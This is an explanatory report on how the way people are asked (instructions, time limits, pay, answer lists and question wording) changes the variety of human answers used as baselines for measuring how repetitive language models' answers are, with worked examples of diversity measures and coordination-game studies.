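# How instructions, time, pay, examples and repetition change the variety of human answers to open-ended questions

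## Why the way people are asked matters when their answers become a yardstick

When a question has no single right answer, people answer it differently, and how much their answers vary depends partly on how they are asked. Psychologists who study creativity have worked with such questions for decades, and their results have recently found a second use. Researchers want to know whether language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) give everyone much the same answer, and they usually test this by comparing the models' answers with a set of answers from people.

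In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) asked three language models, fifty times each, for a marketing slogan for a new smartphone. They made a similar request to 95 people in the United States, who wrote 659 slogans. They measured how alike the slogans in each set were, then divided the variety of each model's set by the variety of the human set. They call this the human-relative diversity ratio, and a value of 1 means that a model's slogans vary as much as people's do. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.18, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about two thirds.

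The denominator of that fraction comes from the 95 people, who had three minutes and earned the local minimum wage. With an hour to think, or a prize for the most unusual slogan, they might have written a more varied set or a less varied one. Either would have changed the scores of all three models, even if the models' own slogans had stayed the same.

### Prompts, baselines and conditions

A request for a slogan is an open-ended prompt, a question or task with many acceptable answers. Such prompts need not call for creativity. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how many different answers a model gives, includes requests to tell a riddle, recommend a car, list a capital city in Africa and roll an imaginary twenty-sided die. The question about Africa is factual but has dozens of correct answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorts the open-ended prompts that people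 send to language models into six broad categories, including creative writing and brainstorming, and 17 narrower ones. It also finds that a single model repeats itself and that models from different companies give similar answers.

One-word questions make the sameness easy to see. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to name a tree, and "oak" made up 95% of the answers. People may favor "oak" too, so the figure means little without knowing how often they say it. Parikh therefore compared the models' answers with published records of the words people give when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that both sources covered.

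Those records serve as a human baseline, a set of answers against which researchers compare a model's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human abilities, recommends testing people under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Practice varies a good deal. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions about when to depart from a norm, had seven paid online workers judge each of 1,200 scenarios after reading the same instructions as the models. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, hired 24 people with relevant research experience, paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. In Zhang and colleagues' study,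 eight of the researchers answered 100 of their own prompts. They regarded the result as an approximate lower bound on human variety because all eight worked or studied at one institution.

Their caveat is about who answered, which is separate from how they were asked. This report uses "elicitation condition" for any feature of how researchers obtain an answer, including the wording of the request, the time allowed, the pay, the examples shown and the number of answers each person must give. The same eight people might have given a wider or narrower set of answers under another condition.

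Published reports often leave these features out. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Most such questions have a right answer, so the audit is only indirect evidence about slogans and riddles, but it suggests that reports tend to pay little attention to the human side of a comparison.

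### The participant's side

Many human baselines come from crowdsourcing, which means recruiting people through an online platform such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk to do short tasks for pay. A participant typically works alone and completes the task in one session. They agree to take part, read a page of instructions, type their responses, answer a few questions about age and education, and are paid by the task or by the hour. The researcher never meets them.

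Azad and Baten recruited participants through Prolific, told them to imagine they were on the marketing team of a technology company, and asked for novel and appropriate slogans of at most six words. Each person had to write at least three and was encouraged to write as many as possible. They wrote about seven on average, which leaves at most 26 seconds per slogan. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) also used Prolific, but had each participant enter ten ideas for fitness products, one per page, with the earlier ideas still available to look at.

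Researchers are not in the room with participants in such studies, so they monitor them remotely. Deng and colleagues recorded how long each participant spent on screens other than the survey and excluded anyone who spent more than 10% of the session on them, which cut the sample from 121 to 99. The workers who supplied the baseline for *GAIN* occasionally saw dummy scenarios that told them which button to press, a standard way to catch people who are not reading. Checks like these can remove inattentive participants and some of those who consult a chatbot, but they show much less about whether an attentive participant kept looking for a better idea or stopped at the first passable one.

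Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, used data from laboratory sessions with 81 psychology students. The students sat at an empty desk in a quiet room and spoke their ideas aloud to a recorder while an experienced researcher ran the session. Domanti and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier comparisons of people with language models, and they list "paid Prolific participants" among the main limitations of four. They acknowledge that their own sample has the opposite problem, because psychology students may be more motivated in a psychology experiment than most people would be.

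### The model's side

A language model writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from all the text before it, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Researchers collect a set of answers by sending the same prompt many times, which is called repeated sampling. They usually start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Parikh sent each of 96 prompts to each model eight times in this way. Azad and Baten's prompt asked for one slogan per conversation, whereas their human participants each wrote several.

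In this arrangement, each new conversation stands in for a different person. The analogy is convenient but not obviously right. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car to buy will probably repeat the same answer, while a crowd will name many cars, and it is debatable which of the two a model should resemble. Deng and colleagues imitated a human session more closely. They asked a model for ten ideas in a row, kept its earlier ideas in the conversation, and treated the ten as one simulated participant's work.

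Temperature controls how much chance affects each draw from a model. At low values the model nearly always takes the most probable continuation, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often. Researchers who study variety commonly set it to 1.0. Raising the temperature helps somewhat, and in Azad and Baten's tests every model came closer to human variety at the highest temperature than at the lowest, on every task. But the effect is fairly small. Deng and colleagues found that a higher temperature did not close the gap with people. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and changing another sampling setting together reduced the variety of a model's output by 11% on one measure, while further training of the same model reduced it by 62%.

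Researchers are also losing control of the temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user requests, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT-5 models*, posted an error message showing that one GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1.

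Wording has larger effects. One popular method is to give the model a persona, a short description of someone whose point of view it should adopt. Deng and colleagues drew 99 personas at random from a large public collection, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Without personas, the model's ideas covered 89 distinct combinations of fitness purpose, psychological need and product type. With personas, they covered 208, the same number as the human participants' ideas. When Azad and Baten used 32 personality profiles instead, GPT-5.4's ratio on the slogan task rose from 0.18 to 0.93.

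Just asking for variety is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues told models that they were producers of unique answers, which increased variety only slightly. When the researchers instead asked for a different answer each time and left the previous answers in view, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight human authors.

A model's variety therefore depends on the conditions it is tested under. Researchers now routinely vary those conditions for models, but the people in the same studies generally answer under just one. Deng and colleagues complain that studies rarely match what they ask of people with what they ask of models, and often give the model a helpful instruction that no human participant receives. If a few sentences about a retired politician can shift a model's score that far, the variety of people's answers probably also depends on the wording, the time they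 are given and the pay.

### The alternative uses task

Much of the evidence on how people respond to such conditions comes from creativity tests, especially the alternative uses task, which *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) credits to work that Guilford published in 1967. Participants are given the name of a common object, such as a brick or a fork, and list uses for it other than the normal one, typically within a time limit. In the data that Azad and Baten used, people suggested using a shoe as a doorstop and as a bed for a hamster. Researchers still regularly use the task to compare people with machines. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), for example, compares 240 people's uses for a brick with those of 66 language models.

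Psychologists score the resulting lists in several ways. Fluency is the number of ideas a person gives. Flexibility is the number of different categories those ideas fall into. Someone who suggests using a brick as a doorstop, a paperweight and a bookend has a fluency of three but little flexibility, since every idea uses the brick as a weight. Grinding it into red pigment would add a second category. Originality is how far an idea is from common or expected ones. Judges may rate it on a scale, researchers may count how rarely the idea occurs in a larger group, or a computer may estimate how remote its meaning is from the object. Some studies also score elaboration, the amount of detail in each idea.

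All of these scores describe one person's ideas and don't measure how much people in a group differ from one another. A hundred participants could all think of the same clever use for a brick, and judges might rate every answer as original.

The task also shows that the same instruction can set different conditions for a person and a program. Domanti and colleagues asked students and ChatGPT-4o to list as many original uses as possible for a shoe and a fork, with three minutes for each object, but enforced the limit only for the students. The half of the students with lower originality scores listed 12 uses on average and the other half 19, while ChatGPT-4o listed 44. Domanti and colleagues suggest that weak motivation, fatigue and time pressure may have held back the less original students in particular, but they did not test this.

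### Why the direction of error matters

Would the 95 slogan writers, and the people behind many similar baselines, have differed more from one another if researchers had asked them under other conditions? The answer isn't obvious, because haste could make their answers look either more alike or more varied. A hurried, modestly paid participant may type the first slogan that comes to mind, and if many people share the same first thoughts, the set will look more uniform than it would after an hour's work. But haste also produces typing errors, unfinished phrases and answers that miss the point, and a similarity measure can count all of these as variety.

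A model's score on this ratio depends on how varied the human answers are. Azad and Baten measured crowding, the average similarity between two slogans from the same set, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was about 0.60 for people and 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting crowding from 1 gives variety, about 0.40 for people and 0.28 for Claude, so Claude scores about two thirds. If better conditions had lowered human crowding to 0.50, the same Claude slogans would score 0.55, and the published score would be too high. If careful elicitation had instead raised human crowding to 0.70, they would score 0.92, and the published score would be too low.

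Tests of ability raise the same worry. *CogArena* (2026) gives AI agents tasks from behavioural experiments. One of its human baselines comes from a version of the task that was probably harder than the agents' version, so it describes the agents' scores on that task as optimistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires any report with a human baseline to state how long participants had and what resources they could use. The reason given is that poorly elicited human performance makes a model look more dangerous than it is. When variety is being measured, the same mistake makes a model look less repetitive than it is, because the people it is compared with seem repetitive too.

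The way people are asked matters more when the human and model results are close. GPT-5.4's plain slogans had a crowding of 0.93, and no reasonable change to the human baseline would make people's slogans that similar to one another. Claude with personality profiles had a ratio of 0.96, so a human set only 4% less varied would have matched it.

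## What spread is, and how it differs from originality

Spread is how much the answers in a set differ from one another. The ratio that Azad and Baten report depends on how they measured it, and different measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders. Spread describes a whole set of answers, whereas originality describes a single answer, so a condition that makes people more original may not make their answers more varied.

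### Counting repeated answers

Suppose a researcher asks ten people for a use for a brick. Five say doorstop, three say paperweight and two say weapon. The researcher then asks ten other people and tells them to be unusual. Six suggest grinding the brick into pigment, and the other four each give an answer that nobody else gives.

The simplest measure of spread is the number of distinct answers, which is three for the doorstop group and five for the pigment group. In this count, an answer given by one person matters as much as an answer given by six.

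Entropy takes popularity into account. If p is the share of the group that gave a particular answer, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up over all the distinct answers. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when N people all give different answers. It is 1.49 bits for the doorstop group and 1.77 for the pigment group.

The coordination index is the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer. If m people out of N gave a particular answer, then

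c = Σ m(m − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The top of the fraction counts the pairs of people who gave the same answer, and the bottom counts all pairs, with each pair counted twice in both. A lower value means more spread. For the doorstop group, c is (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1) / (10×9), or 0.31. For the pigment group, it is (6×5) / (10×9), or 0.33, because an answer that only one person gives adds nothing to the top. The index suits experiments in which people try to match a stranger's answer, but it works for any answers that a researcher can sort into groups.

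The pigment group has more spread by the first two measures and very slightly less by the coordination index. The gap on the index is negligible, since one person switching from paperweight to doorstop would move the doorstop group from 0.31 to 0.38. The measures do disagree, though, because of the four one-off answers. Hill (1973) showed in *Diversity and evenness* that three measures ecologists use, the number of species, entropy and Simpson's index (of which c is a version), belong to one continuum and differ only in how much weight they give to rarer species. The one-offs matter to a company that wants as many ideas as possible, but the coordination index more directly measures the chance that two people will come up with the same slogan.

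All three measures require someone to decide which answers are the same. Researchers usually put rephrasings of one idea, such as "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight", in the same bucket and count them as one answer, but the sorting is partly a matter of taste. Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025), in *MUSERAG*, examined data in which two trained assistants had independently sorted the same ideas, about 1,140 for each task. The assistants broadly agreed on which ideas belonged together, but one drew finer distinctions, and that alone led to about 400 buckets per task, over 70% more than the other's 231 or so. Counts from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the same people, or the same program, sorted both sets.

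Long answers are harder to sort into groups. A common strict rule treats two texts as equivalent only if each implies the other, and *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) points out that this rule counts two long texts with trivial differences as distinct. The paper instead uses a language model to judge whether two texts are similar enough, then groups all texts connected by a chain of similar pairs. However, the texts at the two ends of a long chain may have little in common.

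### Embeddings, crowding and the diversity ratio

Counting distinct answers works badly for slogans, because people rarely repeat one word for word. Of the 659 slogans in Azad and Baten's human set, 650 were different strings, so exact matching would make the set look almost perfectly varied even if many of them promised much the same thing.

Researchers get around this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program computes from a text. The program is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

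Azad and Baten rescale the cosine so that similarity runs from 0 to 1:

K(x, y) = [1 + cos(x, y)] / 2

Crowding, which they write as κ, is the average of K over all pairs of answers in a set. They then compare a model with people in two ways:

excess crowding: Δ = max(0, κ_model − κ_human)

human-relative diversity ratio: ρ = (1 − κ_model) / (1 − κ_human)

Excess crowding is 0.33 for GPT-5.4's slogans. It is zero whenever the ratio is 1 or more, so it can't show whether a model matches or exceeds human variety.

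Crowding is closely related to the coordination index. If K is 1 for two answers in the same bucket and 0 otherwise, the average of K over all pairs is exactly c. The embedding adds partial credit for similar answers in different buckets. A doorstop and a paperweight both use the brick as a weight, but the coordination index treats them as no more alike than a doorstop and pigment.

A large set of arrows can't all point away from one another, so their average cosine can't fall much below 0 and, after the rescaling, crowding can't fall much below 0.5. The human slogans, at 0.60, already had about four fifths of the greatest possible variety on this measure, which limits how far a more varied human baseline could lower a model's score. Human crowding of 0.50 would cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on slogans to 0.55, but people who are all advertising the same phone are unlikely to give answers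 that varied. The score is a ratio, so it can keep rising, with no comparable limit, as the human answers become more alike.

### What similarity scores miss

An embedding reflects wording as well as ideas. On the alternative uses task, GPT-5.4's ratio was 0.53 when Azad and Baten used embeddings, but 0.87 when they had a language model sort the answers into buckets and measured how often two answers named the same use. Some of the difference may come from GPT-5.4 describing different uses in similar phrases. Some is probably arithmetic, because if two people seldom name the same use, human variety is close to its maximum of 1, and a model can repeat itself noticeably without its ratio falling far. A ratio of 0.87 still means that at least 13% of the pairs of GPT-5.4's answers named the same use. Ratios from different measures therefore can't be compared directly, although the three models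 ranked in the same order on both measures here.

Stories show the same sensitivity. GPT-5.4's ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.51 when Azad and Baten replaced each story with a one-sentence plot summary, which removed most of the style and left the events.

Measures that count words have the opposite weakness, since two people can express the same idea in different words. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) measured variety of words and variety of meanings in the output of six models and found almost no relation between the two, with a correlation of −0.14. Readers therefore can't infer one from a study that reports only the other.

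Length can distort these scores too. A popular word-based measure divides the number of different words or phrases in a text by the total number. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) notes that the proportion of repeated words grows as a text gets longer, so a six-word answer will usually score higher than a sixty-word answer from the same person. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the score by the value expected for random text of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each response against others of similar length. People who have more time or better pay may well write more, and an uncorrected score could then show a fall in variety when only the length had changed.

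Averaging over pairs also hides how a set is arranged. If five people write one slogan, five write another, and the two slogans have a similarity of 0.5, crowding is 0.72. Crowding is also 0.72 for ten different slogans if every pair has a similarity of 0.72. The coordination index distinguishes the two sets, at 0.44 for the first and 0 for the second. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) makes the same objection to pairwise measures, arguing that a few widely separated clusters can make a set look more diverse than it is.

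In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) divide diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one component at a time, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the measure used for crowding, did fairly well on simulated data. On sentences from Wikipedia, its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half, and several alternatives beat it on all three components. The paper's first recommendation is to avoid using mean pairwise distance.

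That is a serious criticism, but it may not fully apply to a few dozen slogans. Su and colleagues did not test sets that small or answers to a single prompt, and their results depended on the program that computed the embeddings. With one program, mean pairwise distance responded weakly to both variety and balance. With another, it did reasonably well on both. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of naming a set of measures in advance and not relying on any single one. If a condition changes spread on all of them, the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the change.

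### Why distinct answers need equal samples

One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts is to roll an imaginary twenty-sided die. Ten rolls of a real one produce about 8 different numbers on average, and fifty produce about 18. Someone who compared ten people's answers with fifty from a model could therefore conclude that the model was more than twice as varied, even if both sets of answers were as random as real rolls.

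Dividing by the number of answers doesn't fix this. The ten rolls give 8 different numbers out of 10, or 80%, while the fifty give 18 out of 50, or 36%, so the same die looks less varied in the larger sample. If a source can give only a limited number of different answers, the proportion that are distinct must shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, had this problem when they compared models that had given different numbers of usable answers.

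Measures that compare pairs are less affected by sample size. For the die, the chance that two rolls match is 1 in 20, and the coordination index averages 0.05 whether there are ten rolls or fifty. In general, its average equals Σ p², where p now stands for each answer's share in the whole population. A small sample makes the index less precise, but doesn't push it up or down on average. Few measures have this property. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021), in *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, note that researchers often cannot estimate a community's diversity without bias from a random sample, which is partly why ecologists have worked so hard to make samples comparable.

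When samples differ in size, the usual remedy is to take a random subset of the larger one, equal in size to the smaller, count the distinct answers in it, and average the count over many such subsets. Azad and Baten match sample sizes even though sample size affects crowding less. For tasks on which people gave several answers, they also draw people first and then one answer from each, so that people who gave many answers don't count for more. Their crowding estimates for models changed by no more than about 0.1% between 40 and 50 answers. The estimate for human stories fell by 2% between 25 and 35, but those samples were smaller.

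### When originality and spread coincide

Most people would consider the pigment group's answers more original than the doorstop group's. *Breaking Homogeneity* reproduces a guide for scoring originality. Judges give 1 point to a use that doesn't differ from the object's normal one and 5 to a use that is unexpected and very different from all familiar ones. Using a book to weigh things down earns 2 points, because people often do it, and using one as a roof tile earns 5. The judge needs to know how people use books, but not what others in the group answered. If all ten people had proposed pigment, all ten could have received a high score, even though the coordination index would be 1, the least possible spread.

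Originality can also change while spread stays the same. Suppose the doorstop group still split five, three and two, but the answers were pigment, bed warmer and xylophone key. Originality would rise sharply, but the number of distinct answers, the entropy and the coordination index would not change, because they depend only on how many people gave each answer.

There is one way of scoring originality that does turn it into spread. Psychologists often define an answer's originality as its rarity, and the simplest version is 1 minus the share of people who gave it. If that share comes from the person's own group, each answer scores 1 − p. A proportion p of the group receives that score, so the group's average is

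Σ p(1 − p) = 1 − Σ p²

which is a measure of spread. In the doorstop group, five people score 0.5, three score 0.7 and two score 0.8, for an average of 0.62. In the pigment group, six people score 0.4 and four score 0.9, for an average of 0.60. On this definition the people who thought of pigment are slightly less original as a group than the people who thought of doorstops. If each person is compared only with the other nine, the average becomes exactly 1 − c.

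Averaging other rarity scores over a group also measures the group's spread. Bangash and colleagues examine a score that gives each answer 1/m, where m is the number of people who thought of it. When each person gives one answer, the group's average is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of people, which is 0.3 for the doorstop group and 0.5 for the pigment group. If each answer instead scores −log₂ p, where p is the share of people who gave it, the average is the group's entropy. Choosing a rarity score therefore also means choosing a measure of spread, and the choice can reverse which group scores higher.

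Originality is no longer tied to the spread of a group's answers when the frequency of each idea is measured in a different group. In the Torrance tests, a long-established family of creativity tests, researchers first collect answers from a sample of the general population and record how often each idea occurs. *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022) gives the originality score as 1 − f, where f is the idea's frequency in that sample. If 1% of the sample proposed pigment, everyone who later proposes it scores 0.99, however many people in their own group give the same answer.

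Pooling the groups before scoring also breaks the link between originality and spread, and it makes scores depend on group size. With ten people in each group, the pooled averages are 0.81 for the doorstop group and 0.80 for the pigment group, because six mentions make pigment the most common answer in the pool. If the doorstop group had 100 people with the same split between answers, the averages would be 0.65 and 0.96. The pigment group's average rises only because the pool contains more conventional people. An experiment that pools a large ordinary group with a small group given special instructions could report a large gain in originality for this reason alone, and that gain would be almost no evidence of whether the instructions made people differ more from one another.

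### Careless and off-topic answers

Suppose two more people join the doorstop group, and one types "asdf" and the other "nice survey". The number of distinct answers rises from three to five and the coordination index falls from 0.31 to 0.21. The group looks more varied on both measures, even though neither new answer is a use for a brick.

Most measures of spread have this weakness, and it can reverse a conclusion. Shypula and colleagues asked language models for short stories and had another model judge how varied and how good the stories were. A version of Llama 3.1 without any training to follow instructions scored 70 out of 100 for variety, while a version with that training, called Tulu 3, scored 25. But much of the untrained model's output was incoherent. Once they took quality into account, the scores were 10 and 19. They call this second quantity effective semantic diversity, and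 compute it for each pair of answers as

d(x, y) = V(x) × V(y) × [1 − S(x, y)]

where V is the quality of an answer from 0 to 1 and S is the similarity of the two answers. A pair contributes nothing if either answer is worthless.

Among the twelve brick answers, 79% of pairs differ if the two junk answers are included. If the researcher gives the junk answers a quality of 0 and the rest a quality of 1, the figure falls to 47%. This measures how much usable variety the researcher gets from everyone who took part, so it mixes spread with carelessness. If the researcher removes the junk and compares only the ten valid answers, 69% of pairs differ, which measures how much the usable answers vary. Shypula and colleagues found that the choice of measure also matters for computer programs. Models with extra training on people's preferences produced more usable variety overall, because more of their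 programs ran, but the programs that ran repeated one another more often.

When comparing a model with a human baseline, it is better to count only valid answers from both and to report the number of invalid answers separately. Otherwise a model could look repetitive only because it makes fewer typing errors than people do. Researchers should match sample sizes after removing invalid answers, since more may be removed from one group than the other.

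The rule works only if raters judge validity separately from originality. In *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024), raters give each alternative use separate scores from 0 to 5 for following the instructions, feasibility and originality. A single overall rating would be riskier, because a judge who dislikes strange answers could throw out the rarest ones and make the group look more uniform than it was. Grinding a brick into pigment, for example, is odd but valid. Duplicates are also valid, and Azad and Baten kept theirs because repetition is part of what crowding measures.

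The rule removes junk answers but not lazy ones, since the first passable slogan that comes to mind is still a valid answer. It therefore corrects for carelessness that inflates spread, but not for any effect of haste that makes people's answers more alike.

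## Being told to answer freely, to match others or to be original

Economists have measured more directly than psychologists how instructions change the spread of answers. They study coordination games, in which two people who can't communicate win only by giving the same answer, so they routinely count how often answers repeat. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) gave two groups of people requests such as "name any flower" and "write down any year". The first group could answer however they wished. The second group could also write anything, but each person was told to try to give the same answer as a randomly chosen partner in the room, whose identity they would never learn.

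Roses made up 35% of the flowers named in the first group and 67% in the second. The most popular year was 1971 in the first group, with 8% of the answers, and 1990 in the second, with 61%.

*Common salience*, a set of lecture slides by Geurts, gives the most common answers to four of the questions. The percentages are consistent with groups of 88 people answering freely and 90 trying to match. Together, the percentages and group sizes are enough to estimate the coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer. Each estimate is a range because the slides list only the most common answers. The low end assumes that no two people gave the same unlisted answer, and the high end assumes as much overlap among the unlisted answers as the listed percentages allow.

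| Request | Top answer, free | Top answer, matching | Index, free | Index, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose, 35% | rose, 67% | 0.16–0.18 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Any year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% | 0.02–0.05 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Any color | blue, 39% | red, 59% | 0.27–0.28 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% | 0.03–0.05 | 0.20–0.22 |

Two people who answered freely had about a one in six chance of naming the same flower, compared with nearly one in two for people who were trying to match. When people were asked to name a year, the chance of a match rose at least sevenfold. It rose least for colors, where most people who answered freely already chose blue or red.

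Trying to match changed which answers were most common, as well as making the usual answers more common. Red overtook blue, 1 overtook 7, and 1990, presumably the current year, overtook 1971. Geurts distinguishes what stands out to one person from what stands out to people jointly, and notes that people may not notice the second kind of answer until they need to agree. For example, someone with no partner to match may write down the year they were born, while someone trying to match looks for a year that a stranger would also think of.

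The pattern holds for a wider range of questions. In *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) asked 100 students at the University of East Anglia to match a stranger's answer in 16 categories, including fruits, superheroes and supermarket chains. The researchers then drew one category at random, and the pairs who had matched on it shared a pot worth £5 for each person in the session. When students could name anything in the category, the index averaged 0.45. It was 0.53 for flowers, 0.34 for colors and 0.18 for positive numbers, the same ranking as among the people who tried to match in the 1994 experiment.

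### When nobody states an aim

People asked to "name any flower" aren't told what the answer is for, so they might name their favorite, the first one that comes to mind or the one that seems most typical. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested how much this ambiguity matters in a second experiment, with 198 students at the same university. Each student answered seven versions of the question for each of eight categories. For colors, for example, one version asked for their favorite color and another for the best-known color. Some students could write any answer, while others chose from five options. The students then guessed how a randomly chosen student had answered the same seven versions for the other eight categories, and could win money for a correct guess.

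The table gives the coordination index for each wording, averaged over the 16 categories. The researchers did not ask for "an example" when students had a list to choose from.

| What the question asked for | Own answer, free naming | Guess at another's answer, free naming | Own answer, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least similar | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Favorite | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| The most similar | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
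| An example | 0.21 | 0.43 | – |
| The most frequently mentioned | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| The top of the most natural ranking | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The best known | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Changing a few words of the question raised the index from 0.06 to 0.42, although the same students answered every version. Students who named the best-known item agreed almost as often as the students in the first experiment, who were trying to match. Asking for people's favorite car maker would probably produce a very different human baseline from asking for the best-known one, even with the same people, time and pay.

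For every wording, guesses about someone else's answer varied less than people's own answers. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues note that Bardsley and others found a similar result in 2010, and suggest that people's tastes differ more than their beliefs about which taste is most common. If so, participants may give more conventional answers without being told to match anyone, if they wonder what most people would say or what the researcher expects.

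Ambiguity can also create spread. Suppose half of a group takes a question to mean one thing and half takes it to mean another. If people who share the first reading agree with probability a, people who share the second agree with probability b, and people with different readings agree with probability x, then in a large group

c = a/4 + b/4 + x/2

because a quarter of all pairs share the first reading, a quarter share the second, and half are mixed. The guesses provide real values for these probabilities. Two students who were both guessing someone's "example" agreed 42% of the time, two who were both guessing someone's "least similar" item agreed 10% of the time, and one of each agreed 8% of the time. (The 42% comes from a separate calculation in the study and differs slightly from the 43% in the table.) An even mixture of the two would have an index of 0.17, well below 0.26, the average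 for the two groups separately. Much of the variety in the mixed group would come from people answering different questions.

This complicates comparisons with language models. If some people in Parikh's human baseline named a tree they love and others named a typical one, their answers varied partly because they interpreted the question differently. A model that interprets the request the same way every time lacks this source of variety. Whether a researcher should count it depends on the purpose of the comparison. People really do differ in how they interpret a question, but a clearer question would remove some of this variety without changing anyone's knowledge or imagination.

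### Choosing from a list

Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*, compared people trying to match others, people trying to differ from others and people with no aim. They showed each of 160 US residents recruited on Prolific ten sets of three country names, such as Spain, Angola and Norway. The researchers ranked the names in each set by how often they appear in books published since 2000.

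Participants had one of four roles. Coordinators won ten pence whenever they chose the same country as a partner who was also trying to match. Pickers chose a country with no partner and no bonus. Seekers and hiders played hide-and-seek in pairs, in which the seeker won ten pence if both chose the same country and the hider won it if they chose different ones.

| Role | Chose the most frequent name | Chose the middle name | Chose the least frequent name |
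|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Picker | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| Seeker | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Hider | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Coordinators almost never chose the least frequent name, while hiders chose it nearly as often as the other two. Across the ten sets, the hiders' choices did not differ significantly from an even split. Sontuoso and Bhatia explain the pattern by assuming that most people think only a step or two ahead. Coordinators expect others to favour familiar names, so they do the same. Hiders expect seekers to look for familiar names, so they avoid them. Some seekers do look for them, while others anticipate the hiders' move and avoid them too.

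The pickers are most like survey participants who are given no particular aim. They chose the most frequent name about as often as the coordinators did, although they got no reward for choosing it. Their answers were still somewhat more varied, because they chose the least frequent name more than twice as often as the coordinators did.

People also adjusted their answers to what they knew about their partner. In another of Sontuoso and Bhatia's experiments, 40 Americans and 40 Britons tried to choose the same word as a partner from sets of words, mostly for food and drink, in which the most frequent word differed between American and British English. Participants chose their own country's most frequent word 50% of the time when they knew their partner lived there, 42% when they knew nothing about the partner, and about 31% when they knew the partner lived in the other country.

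These results show that people can deliberately move towards or away from the obvious answer. They are weaker evidence about open-ended prompts, because choosing from a list is different from producing an answer. A participant who sees Tuvalu next to Morocco can choose it just as easily, whereas few people asked to name a country would think of it. A list of three also limits how much answers can vary, because even two people choosing at random agree a third of the time. People who freely named a flower in the 1994 experiment agreed only about half as often.

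When people choose from a list, its order also affects their answers. Open questions avoid this because they have no list. In a first experiment, 91 coordinators all saw the names in the same order. They chose a name that wasn't the most frequent in its set 45% of the time when it was at the top of the list, 21% when it was in the middle and 16% when it was at the bottom.

In the first experiment by Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, the students who were trying to match others named anything they liked in half of the categories and chose from the five most common pilot answers in the other half. The average index was slightly lower with the list (0.41) than without it (0.45), although the researchers had expected the list to make matching easier. With the list, the most popular answer also changed in half of the 16 categories, for example from iron to gold for metals and from Ford to Ferrari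 for car makers.

This seems to be because lists encourage different strategies. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues estimated which of their seven wordings best described how students had tried to match. When naming freely, students mostly seemed to give an example of the category or its best-known member, and did not seem to rely on favorites at all. With a list, favorites accounted for about a third of the choices.

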